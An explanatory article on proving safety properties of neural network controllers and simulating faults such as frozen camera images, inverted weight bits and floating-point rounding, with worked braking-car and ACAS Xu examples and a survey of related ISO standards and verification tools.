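# Fault scenarios and repeated simulation in the safety verification of neural networks

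## Neural networks, safety proofs and faults

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks to estimate distances from camera images, to advise aircraft when to turn and to control vehicles. A wrong output in these uses can kill people, so researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a given network never produces certain wrong outputs.

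A proof of this kind covers only the function. A car that relies on the function also needs a camera to supply the input, a memory chip to hold the numbers, a processor to do the arithmetic and brakes to act on the result, and any of these can fail. Engineers study such failures by simulating the whole car many times, with a different fault scenario in each run. A fault scenario specifies which part fails and how. The practice combines network verification, a young field whose annual tool competition began in 2020, with the much older study of how computers fail.

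### What a neural network computes

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer.

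*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two inputs feed two "hidden" neurons, which sit between the inputs and the output, and these feed one output neuron. For the inputs 1 and 2, one hidden neuron computes −1 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 5 = 12, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The other computes 3 × 1 − 8 × 2 + 6 = −7, which ReLU turns into 0. The output neuron has no ReLU and computes −0.5 × 12 + 1 × 0 + 2 = −4.

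Networks in real controllers do the same thing with more neurons. During training, a computer adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match a set of examples. In the systems discussed here, they then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Training does not fully describe correct behaviour because, as Clavière and colleagues observe, the examples specify what the network should do at certain points but not for the inputs in between.

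### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

Running the small network on the inputs 1 and 2 is a test, and it settles what happens at that one point. A proof has to cover a whole set of inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

The claim is that for every input x in the set X, the network's output f(x) has the property ψ. A single input in X whose output lacks the property is a counterexample and refutes the claim.

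Such a proof can be done by hand for the small network. Suppose its first input is between 0.9 and 1.1 and its second is between 1.9 and 2.1. The sum in the first hidden neuron is then at least −1.1 + 7.6 + 5 = 11.5 and at most −0.9 + 8.4 + 5 = 12.5. The sum in the second is at most 3.3 − 15.2 + 6 = −5.9, so its ReLU output is always 0. The network's output must therefore be between −4.25 and −3.75. If the property to be proved is "the output is negative", this proves it for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges, which no list of test runs could do.

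Researchers call this method interval bound propagation. It treats quantities as independent even when they are not, which can make its ranges too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. Adding (a + b) to (a − b) gives 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives each bracket the range −2 to 2, so it gives the sum the range −4 to 4, twice the true width. Ranges that are too wide never produce a false proof, but they can leave a true property unproved. Verification tools therefore use tighter bounds, and where these are still too loose, they split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every instance. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes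 networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge in practice.

A tool can thus finish with a proof, with a counterexample, or without an answer. Scoring at the annual competition reflects that a wrong answer is much worse than none. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned 0, and an incorrect result lost 150. They also describe a problem that arises even when no part is faulty. Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so an input very close to the limit of a property can pass on one machine and fail on another.

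### The closed loop

The properties so far relate one input to one output. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. When the car brakes, for example, the next image shows the obstacle at a different distance and closing more slowly. The network and the system it acts on form a closed loop. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses "open-loop" for proofs about the network alone and "closed-loop" for proofs about the network and the physics together, and notes that closed-loop proofs are often even harder.

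Clavière and colleagues define a closed-loop property using a set of possible initial states and a set of erroneous states, such as collisions. At regular intervals, the controller reads the state of the physical system and computes a command, which holds for the next interval. The system is safe if it cannot reach an erroneous state from any initial state within a time limit. Computing the reachable states exactly is generally impossible when the physics is nonlinear, so the verifier computes a larger set that is certain to contain them and checks that this set includes no erroneous state.

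The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows why open-loop proofs are not enough. It advises an unmanned aircraft to carry on or to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The original design used lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes. A proposed replacement uses 45 small networks that take up about 3 megabytes, and these became a standard test case for verification tools. A typical open-loop property requires the networks to advise a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

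Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, advice is followed exactly and at once, and the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. They usually found near-collisions in under a minute. In one, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but their own aircraft was flying too slowly for the turn to prevent the near-collision. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the way, and the networks steered it back into the other's path. A network can obey a rule about when to turn and the aircraft can still collide, because the rule leaves out how fast the aircraft is flying, how sharply it can turn and what the networks will advise a few seconds later.

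Closed-loop proofs are possible within limits. Clavière and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds, put them at the same altitude and divided the initial states into 198,764 small boxes. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states but could not determine whether the rest were safe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that size is still the main obstacle. Their new tool produced results on 10 of 12 standard closed-loop problems, more than any of the five tools they compared it with. None of the six tools could handle the other two problems, a four-rotor drone and a docking spacecraft.

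### Faults, errors and failures

All of these proofs, open-loop and closed-loop, describe systems whose parts work as modelled. For parts that do not, engineers have a vocabulary that goes back to a joint committee formed in 1980. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, give its definitions:

- A **failure** is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
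- An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the established or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose a charged particle strikes the car's memory chip and inverts one bit of a stored weight. The inverted bit is a fault, and it lies dormant until the processor uses that weight. The resulting sums are wrong, and these wrong values are errors. If they make the estimated distance too large and the car brakes too late, the car has failed. These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A distance estimator that reports a wrong distance has failed, and its failure is a fault in the car that contains it.

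Many errors never lead to a failure. In the small network above, the second hidden neuron computes −7, which ReLU turns into 0. If a fault changes that neuron's bias from 6 to 12, the sum becomes −1, ReLU still gives 0 and the output is still −4. The system has masked the fault, because its effect disappeared before reaching the output. If the fault changes the bias to 14 instead, the sum becomes 1 and the output moves to −3. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may not lead to a failure. The system may contain redundancy, by design or by accident, or it may never use the wrong value or may overwrite it in time.

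Under their definition, a system can also fail without anything breaking, if it meets a specification that did not properly describe what the system was for. An aircraft that turns as the rule requires and still collides is close to such a case.

Faults also differ in how long they last. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, give examples from driving. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part, as with a processor that overheating has damaged. A transient fault is temporary and hard to reproduce, like a bit that electromagnetic interference flips in a sensor reading. An intermittent fault comes and goes at irregular intervals: a loose connection to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may drop out only at certain temperatures. (Usage varies. Avižienis and colleagues count transient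 physical faults among the intermittent ones, together with design faults that are hard to reproduce.)

In a closed loop, how long a fault lasts matters a great deal. If a car's controller takes a new sensor reading twenty times a second, one corrupted reading influences the car for a twentieth of a second before the next replaces it, although the car may have moved or changed speed by then. A permanent fault in the same sensor can corrupt every reading until the car stops or hits something.

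### Simulation and fault injection

A simulation is a program that computes how a system changes over time, usually in small steps. For a car, the program computes at each step what the sensors would register, runs the controller on that input, and updates the car's position and speed according to the controller's command. Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a real or simulated system to see what happens. Engineers first did this to hardware in the 1970s, by shorting connections on circuit boards. In a simulator, they can make a part fail at a chosen moment and repeat the run under identical conditions without damaging any equipment.

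They also have to choose where in the chain to introduce the fault, such as in the camera image, a weight in memory or the command sent to the brakes. Nascimento and colleagues altered the information that passes from perception to control, for instance by deleting a vehicle or adding one that did not exist, and left the sensors and perception software unchanged. They ran 9,661 simulations with such distortions and 8,695 without, because a collision in a faulty run can be attributed to the fault only if the car would otherwise have avoided it.

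Simulation runs, like other tests, can miss unsafe behaviour. Bak and Tran measured how severe this limitation can be. After showing that the aircraft system was unsafe, they looked for the danger again with random simulations, in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 unsafe runs on average. With the aircraft starting at different altitudes and converging, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in a hundred batches, so at least 93 of those batches contained none, even though the aircraft can collide.

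### A braking car

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies verification to emergency braking, where a car approaches a stopped vehicle and uses images to decide when to brake, with a control cycle of 0.05 seconds. No one can write down the set of all images that a camera might record, so a second network replaces the camera and generates an image from the distance and four other bounded numbers. The resulting guarantee therefore applies to the system with this network, not with a real camera.

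From here on, the example is a simpler car. It travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 / 16 = 25 m. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, and engineers have proved that the estimate is wrong by at most 2 m for every image in a specified set. The car starts to brake when the estimate reaches 30 m. The true distance is then at least 28 m, so the car stops at least 3 m short of the obstacle.

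This arithmetic assumes that the estimate updates continuously and the brakes act instantly. With a controller cycle of 0.05 seconds, the car would travel 1 m between estimates, and a designer would have to allow for that as well.

The proof supplies only one of the figures behind the 3 m margin, the 2 m. That figure is useful only while the camera delivers images from the stated set, the memory holds the weights that the engineers analysed and the processor computes correctly. The 25 m figure depends on the brakes delivering their full 8 m/s². If any of these parts breaks, the margin may no longer hold.

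## What counts as a fault scenario

Whether the braking car keeps its 3 m margin depends on details that a phrase such as "the camera fails" leaves out. The camera may go black or repeat an old image, for a tenth of a second or until someone repairs it, far from the obstacle or just as the car should brake. A fault scenario fixes these details. Engineers can write one as a tuple, an ordered list with six entries:

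(location, kind, magnitude, onset, duration, operating condition)

A fault's location is the part or piece of data that goes wrong, and its kind is how it goes wrong. Its magnitude is the size of the disturbance, its onset is when the disturbance starts, and its duration is how long the disturbance lasts. The operating condition is everything that would be the same without the fault, such as the car's speed, the weather and the position of the obstacle. Engineers compare the faulty simulation with a reference run, which has the same operating condition but no fault.

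Published definitions vary slightly. *High-Dimensional Fault Tolerance Testing of Highly Automated Vehicles Based on Low-Rank Models* (2024) lists the value, injection time, duration and location of a fault within a "concrete scenario", a driving situation in which every parameter has a definite value. In research on automated driving, "scenario" alone often means such a situation without a fault. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study cars that exchange radio messages with traffic lights and other vehicles. They tie the start of a fault to an event instead of a clock time, because a delayed traffic-light message matters only if the delay occurs when the light changes and the car has to decide.

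For the braking car, two scenarios might look like this:

| Entry | Frozen camera image | Inverted weight bit |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Camera output | Memory cell that holds part of one weight |
| Kind | Camera repeats its last image, then resumes | One bit changes value |
| Magnitude | Whole image | Position of the bit within the number |
| Onset | 31 m from the obstacle | Start of the run |
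| Duration | 0.5 s | Until the software reloads the weights |
| Operating condition | 20 m/s, dry road, stationary obstacle | The same |

### Why each entry matters

Suppose the network estimates distance exactly from each image. If the image freezes when the obstacle is 31 m away, the estimate stays at 31 m, just above the 30 m at which the car brakes. The car travels another 10 m in the half second before the camera recovers. The obstacle is then 21 m away, but the car needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 21) = 8 m/s, about 29 km/h.

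If the same freeze starts at 40 m, it ends at 30 m, just in time for the car to brake as usual. If it starts at 29 m, the car is already braking and continues to brake in response to the frozen image. Only freezes that start between 30 m and 35 m cause a collision. A freeze of a quarter of a second or less never causes one, because it delays braking by at most 5 m, which is within the car's safety margin.

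A fault scenario should also specify what the sensor reports after a freeze, since this can affect whether the car crashes. Nascimento and colleagues simulated slow perception by freezing the perceived positions of other vehicles for about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds and then replaying the stored positions in order, so the controller kept acting on positions that were out of date by that amount. If the braking car's camera did this after a half-second freeze at 40 m, the car would brake at 20 m and hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the camera instead jumped straight to the current image, the same freeze would be harmless.

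How much an inverted bit changes a value depends on the bit's position. The common 32-bit number format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The output neuron of the small network worked through earlier computes −0.5 × 12 + 1 × 0 + 2 = −4. Inverting the last fraction bit of the weight −0.5 changes this output by less than a millionth. Inverting the sign bit changes the output to 8. Inverting the highest exponent bit changes the weight to about −1.7 × 10³⁸, and multiplying that by 12 exceeds the format's range, so the output becomes minus infinity. Of these three inversions, only the sign bit's violates the property "the output is negative". Minus infinity satisfies the property but is of little use as an output. Inverting any one of six other exponent bits also violates the property, because the weight becomes −0.125 or closer to zero and the output rises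 to at least 0.5.

Duration means how long the wrong value lasts, which can be much longer than the event that caused it. A particle strike is over almost at once, but if it changes a fixed weight, the weight stays wrong while the car is driving because nothing rewrites it. If the strike changes an activation instead, the next control cycle replaces the wrong value.

A scenario can contain several faults, each with its own location, kind, magnitude, onset and duration. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) combines a delayed engine-speed reading with an accelerator-pedal sensor that sticks at one value. Sometimes a single event causes all the faults. The international standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If one cause makes both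 sensors wrong in the same way, the comparison detects nothing, and simulating two independent faults with unrelated onsets would not reproduce this failure.

### Fault models and fault hypotheses

A fault model describes how a part can misbehave without specifying exactly where or when. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, name the simplest ones for digital hardware: "stuck-at-0" and "stuck-at-1" for a permanent fault that holds a bit at one value, and "bit-flip" for a transient fault that inverts it. A fault model becomes a scenario when the location, onset, duration and operating condition are specified. The small network has nine weights and biases, so if each takes 32 bits, the model "one stored bit changes value" gives 288 scenarios for every choice of onset, duration and operating condition.

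A fault hypothesis limits the faults a system must tolerate. For example, "at most one wrong bit at a time" excludes simultaneous errors in any of the 41,328 pairs of bits in the same network. Each of these double errors is still a fault scenario that engineers may simulate, but a collision in that simulation does not show that the system fails to meet its requirements.

### Where faults occur

In the braking car, a fault can start in the camera. Skoglund and colleagues list four typical sensor failures: the signal leaves the valid range, has a constant offset, sticks at a valid value or oscillates. An out-of-range value is easy to detect. A signal stuck at a plausible value is harder to detect because each reading looks normal and only the lack of change reveals the fault. Faults can also enter after the camera has captured the image, when software resizes it or copies it from one memory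 to another. The fault is then located in the input data, and replacing the camera would not help.

A fault inside the network can be a wrong weight, which persists, or a wrong activation, which lasts for one computation. The fault can also be in the processor. A defective multiplication circuit can corrupt sums in every layer and may cause errors in other programs that use it. Listing a few wrong activations would miss much of this, so the scenario should name the processor as the source of the fault.

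Communication faults delay, lose or alter messages. Wu and colleagues measure a message's age as the current time minus its timestamp. When messages stop arriving, the age of the last one grows, and the receiver can detect this and switch to a safe fallback. But a message with a current timestamp and wrong content passes this check, so the receiver accepts it. With the frozen camera, the car can detect the fault within a few control cycles if each repeated image keeps its old timestamp, but checking the age doesn't help if the camera stamps every copy with the current time.

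The actuators, at the other end of the chain, carry out commands. In one run in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a throttle command changed from 0.2 to 0.6 when the car's safety margin had already shrunk from 20 m to 2 m, and the car crashed. In the braking example, brakes that decelerate the car at only 6 m/s² need 33 m to stop it. The car starts braking 30 m from the obstacle, as designed, and hits it at about 6 m/s.

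The controlled system, here the car's body, wheels and tyres, can also have faults, such as a burst tyre. A wet road may reduce deceleration as much as weak brakes do, but it belongs to the operating condition because no part of the car is broken.

### Describing the source or the effect

A scenario can describe a fault by its source, such as "the graphics processor overheats", or by its effect at an interface, the point where one part of the system passes information to another, such as "the controller receives every position 0.29 seconds late". Nascimento and colleagues describe faults by their effects. They note that delayed perception can come from an overloaded processor, a memory bottleneck, inefficient software or bad timing in the sensor's data link. One scenario that describes the delay can represent all of these causes.

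Under Wu and colleagues' formulas, different sources of faults can be equivalent. If messages come every T seconds with a normal delay of L seconds, losing k in a row makes the receiver's information at least kT + L seconds old at its worst. An extra delay of d seconds makes it at least L + d seconds old. With a message every 0.1 seconds, losing three in a row and adding a 0.3-second delay both give L + 0.3 seconds. A controller that uses only the latest message may be unable to tell these two faults apart.

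Describing faults by their effects saves much modelling because the simulator needs no detailed model of the camera or processor. Engineers can also apply the same scenarios to cars with quite different sensors, and they can test an effect before anyone knows what might cause it.

The main drawback of describing a fault by its effect is that its probability is harder to estimate. A manufacturer can estimate how often a memory chip suffers bit errors, but "positions arrive 0.29 seconds late" has no failure rate of its own. To find one, engineers have to identify the possible sources, estimate how often each produces the delay, and allow for sources that fail together. It is also harder to judge whether the fault is realistic. One distortion in Nascimento and colleagues' simulations multiplies the distances of all crossing vehicles by the same random factor, between 0 and 2, for a whole run.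 This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it does not establish that any real sensor behaves this way.

An effect-level method can also leave out whole types of error. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some earlier methods work by altering or deleting the vehicles present, so they may be unable to add a vehicle that does not exist. Simulating a distortion at one interface also leaves out any other effects of the same fault. For example, an overheated processor might slow both perception and route planning, but a simulation that delays only perception would omit the planning delay.

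Source-level injection keeps these side effects and has a clearer link to failure rates. However, it needs a faithful model of the particular hardware and software, and the results may not apply to another design. Many injected faults will also be masked before they reach the controller, but each still takes a full run.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose the obstacle is an overturned lorry in low sun. The camera takes a clean image and the processor computes exactly what the engineers specified, but the network estimates a distance of 60 m when the true distance is 30 m, and the car crashes. This is not a fault scenario, because the lorry and the sun are part of the operating condition. The run contains no fault, so there is no fault location to record and nothing to remove to obtain a reference run.

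Imperfect training does not count as a fault here, because the reference run would then be undefined. Restoring a bit after a particle strike returns the network to a known state, but nobody has a set of weights that is right for every image and could serve as the reference for an imperfectly trained network. Such a network's weights can still be called faulty in the broad sense of "fault" as the cause of an error.

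A different reference can still expose such cases. Wu and colleagues run the same driving application in a second car that receives the simulator's true information, and they attribute a failure to communication only if this second car stays safe. They can therefore catch a hazard that arises without an injected fault because the other vehicle has no radio and never sends a message. Their comparison also includes the harm from information that was missing or wrong all along, whereas comparison with a fault-free run measures only the effect of the fault.

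In research on power grids, "fault" can mean a fault in the grid rather than in the neural network. When a line short-circuits, for example, automatic switches disconnect it, and the power it carried moves to other lines, which may overload. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) verified networks that predict whether a grid could withstand such a loss. In their smallest example, the network receives four numbers: the outputs of two generators and a wind farm, and the demand at one point. The correct answer is "safe" only if the grid stays within its limits both when intact and after the loss of any one of its six transmission lines, a condition engineers call N-1 security.

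In this design, the lost line is part of the definition of a correct answer, not an input to the neural network or a fault in it. For a network that diagnoses short circuits, measurements from a grid with a short circuit would be ordinary inputs. A fault scenario for either network would be something like a wind-farm meter that sticks at an old reading. If the system under study is instead the grid itself, losing a line is a fault, and "any one line" is the fault hypothesis.

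Hypotheses of this kind can have exceptions. For a grid with 14 nodes, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis left out two lines because the grid was not secure against losing either, so "safe" in that example means safe after the loss of any other single line. Like the distance network facing the lorry, the networks also made mistakes with nothing broken. In the smallest grid, one of them classified 11 of 1,174 unsafe test cases as safe.

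An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. In the 14-node grid, shifting each of the four inputs by 0.5% of its range changed a correct "safe" to a wrong "unsafe". Whether an adversarial input counts as a fault scenario depends on where the change happens. If an attacker alters the data between the meter and the network, the input no longer matches what the meter recorded, and that is a fault with a location and a magnitude. If someone puts a sticker on the obstacle in front of the braking car, the camera records the sticker correctly and every part works as designed, so the sticker belongs to the operating condition. This holds even though altering the camera's data could produce exactly the same image.

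Suppose that radiation inverts a weight bit in one car and an attacker inverts the same bit in another, at the same moment and under the same conditions. All six entries are identical, so one simulation serves for both, but the two cases need different probability arguments. Radiation hits bits at random, and engineers can estimate how often it will hit a dangerous bit at a dangerous time, whereas an attacker with enough access can choose both the bit and the time. If one bit in a million leads to a collision, that ratio may be reassuring about radiation, but it is little help in assessing the risk from an attacker who has found the bit. Skoglund and colleagues note that engineers may call the technique "attack injection" when they use it to evaluate security.

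### How the road-vehicle standards divide the cases

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a memory error, from systematic failures, such as those caused by a programming mistake in every car of a model. It assumes that the intended function would be safe if the system carried it out correctly.

That assumption does not hold for the lorry in low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers cases like this, in which a system without such faults is hazardous because its specification is incomplete or its performance is not good enough. ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures. Duplicating the computer protects against many hardware faults, but two copies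 of the same network make the same mistake about the lorry. Changing the sensor requirements or restricting where the function operates may help. The standard's test methods include injecting "potential triggering conditions", which are circumstances that may expose an insufficiency, much as fault injection exposes the consequences of a fault.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies both approaches to AI. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. As Skoglund and colleagues explain, ordinary software around the network, such as code that prepares its inputs, stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the AI system. Applied to the braking car, the division looks roughly like this:

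| Event | Type of cause | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Defective electronics freeze the camera image | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| Image-resizing code contains a mistake | Systematic failure | ISO 26262 |
| Radiation inverts a weight bit | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 for the memory chip, ISO/PAS 8800 for the network |
| Network misjudges the lorry | Insufficient performance | ISO/PAS 8800, extending ISO 21448 |
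| Attacker inverts a weight bit | Attack on the vehicle | ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard |

The sticker is harder to classify. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, but it covers the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, which include a sticker on an obstacle. These boundaries may change, because ISO lists ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision and has begun work on a series of standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026), whose first part is to cover definitions and concepts.

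## What a proof about a network guarantees when something breaks

For engineers who hold a proof about a network, the cause of a fault matters less than which assumption of the proof it breaks. Their theorem has the form

∀x ∈ X: P(f_W(x))

W stands for all the weights and biases, f_W for the function that the network computes with them, and P for the proved property. For the braking car, X is the specified set of images, and P requires the estimate to be within 2 m of the distance at which the camera took the image. Applying the theorem to a real car takes four premises, and a fault can break any of them:

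| Premise | A fault that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The input lies in X | Defective camera electronics add stripes that no image in X has |
| W is unchanged | A particle strike inverts a bit of a stored weight |
| The arithmetic is as modelled | A damaged multiplication circuit returns wrong products |
| The output arrives on time | An overloaded processor finishes the estimate too late |

A fault cannot make the theorem false, because the theorem is about a mathematical function, not the car. But if a fault violates one of the theorem's premises, the theorem no longer applies. The output may still be fine, as in the small network worked through earlier, where ReLU masked a changed bias and the output stayed at −4. Engineers need other evidence to find out whether the property still holds.

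The model of the whole system determines how late an output can be before the proof no longer applies. In the ACAS Xu model that Clavière and colleagues use, the computation may take up to one control period, which is one second. If overheating slowed it from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, their closed-loop proof would still apply, but it would not if the computation took 1.1 seconds.

### A collision that leaves the theorem true

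Suppose the braking car's network overestimates by the full 2 m that the theorem allows. The estimate then reaches 30 m when the obstacle is 28 m away. If the image freezes just before that moment, the estimate stays just above 30 m and the car does not brake. By the time the camera recovers 0.2 seconds later, the car has travelled another 4 m. It is now 24 m from the obstacle and needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 m/s, about 14 km/h.

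With exact estimates, the car could tolerate freezes of up to 0.25 seconds. The permitted 2 m error in the estimates reduces this to 0.15 seconds.

The theorem remains true. The frozen image belongs to X, the weights are intact, the processor computes correctly, and the estimate is within 2 m of the distance at which the camera took the image. Only the timing premise fails, because that distance is out of date. A monitor that checked whether each image belongs to X would not detect the fault.

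Proving a tighter bound on the estimate would help only a little, since it cannot protect the car from longer freezes. The designer has to include the freeze in the braking calculation. To tolerate a 0.2-second freeze, the car must start braking at an estimate of 25 + 2 + 4 = 31 m. This leaves no margin, and it works only under a fault hypothesis that rules out longer freezes.

### Exact numbers and computer arithmetic

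A proof's assumption about arithmetic can be false even when every part of the system works. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, that assume both they and the network compute with exact real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest.

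In the 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In the 64-bit format it gives 1. The order of the operations matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ from one run to the next.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, the exact function, from the deployed network, the function as a particular computer runs it. If the order of operations varies, the deployed network can produce different outputs for the same input, and a proof about it has to cover all of them.

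To show how much the two can differ, they added a few neurons to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These neurons compute sums like the one above and scramble the classification if the result is unexpected. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled one at a time. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected the sabotage that depended on the number format, or the hardest to detect of the three versions that depended on the order of addition.

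Under their definition, a car that switches to a backup computer of a different type after a failure runs a different deployed network, although W is the same. As a remedy, Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations and having the verifier follow the same order, precision and rounding rules, in which case the proof covers only that environment.

False certificates can occur even in networks that nobody has sabotaged. Murray examined a certifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. It certifies that no input within a distance ε of an image changes the network's answer, provided that the winning class leads every other by more than L × ε, where L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the input changes. For three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search found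 none at the values normally used for these networks, which are 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, so the certifier's results stayed the same, but 32-bit arithmetic leaves rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, a similar change made at least 7.9% of certificates false.

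A certifier can allow for rounding by requiring a larger lead. In Murray's tests, this reduced the share of images certified from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digits and from 46.12% to 18.90% for the colour photographs. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raised the share for the photographs to 32.95%. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's method could certify nothing.

An alternative is to verify the program that runs on the computer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example of an error this can reveal. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. Eight general-purpose software verifiers were tested on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, they gave the correct verdict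 in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%.

For an ordinarily trained 32-bit network, then, rounding has only a small effect, much smaller than that of an inverted sign bit, which changed the small network's output from −4 to 8.

### Proving a property for damaged networks

Engineers can also put the fault inside the theorem:

∀W′ ∈ F, ∀x ∈ X: P(f_W′(x))

F contains every version of the weights that the fault hypothesis allows. A proof that covers all of F still holds after a bit flip the hypothesis allows, because it already covers the damaged network.

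Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built BFAVerifier for this purpose. It handles quantized networks, which store each weight as an integer, here of 4 or 8 bits. The processor multiplies the integer by a fixed step size to approximate the original weight. The tool is named after attacks in which someone can flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, but its proofs also hold for the same flips caused by radiation.

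Their 4-bit example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and the network picks the class with the higher output. The four bits of a stored integer count for −8, 4, 2 and 1, so 1111 means −8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1. When both inputs are 1, the hidden neurons produce 0 and 1, and the first output is 0. The second output depends on a weight stored as 1111. The step size is 1/7, so the weight is −1/7, the second output is −1/7 × 1 ≈ −0.14, and the network picks the first class. Inverting the sign bit turns 1111 into 0111, which is 7. The weight becomes 7/7 = 1, the second output rises to 1, and the network picks the second class. Inverting any one of the other three bits instead gives −5, −3 or −2, so the second output stays negative and the network still picks the first class.

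The naive way to check for such cases is to build one altered network for every possible bit flip and run an ordinary verifier on each. A network with K parameters of Q bits each needs K × Q runs. The smallest digit network in the tests has about 8,280 parameters, so at 8 bits each it needs about 66,000 runs. If two different parameters can each have one inverted bit, the number rises to about 2.2 billion.

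BFAVerifier needs fewer runs because it treats a parameter as a range. The weight −1 in the example can take the values −5, −3, −2, −1 and 7. A single range from −5 to 7 would include 0 to 6, which no flip produces, so the tool separates negative from positive values and gets the range −5 to −1 and the single value 7. For the inputs above, the negative range gives a second output between −5/7 and −1/7. This is always below the first output, so one calculation proves three flips harmless, while the flip that produces 7 fails the check.

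In a real task the inputs vary as well, so the tool has to bound the product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain activation. It builds on the earlier method DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the neurons before it and so keeps track of dependencies that plain interval arithmetic loses. Zhang and colleagues found that bounding the ReLU first and then multiplying by the weight gives needlessly wide bounds, so they bound the two operations together. If the bounds are still too wide, the tool halves the weight's range and checks each half separately, repeating this down to single values if necessary.

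Some parameters remain undecided even then. For these, the tool writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible flip gets an unknown that is either 0 or 1, and a constraint makes these add up to 1, so that exactly one flip occurs. Further constraints describe the network and require its answer to be wrong. If a solver finds values that meet all the constraints, they are a counterexample, with a particular flip and a particular input. If no such values exist, the network tolerates every flip in the list. (This step is exact in theory, but as Szász and colleagues note, solvers can make numerical errors of their own.)

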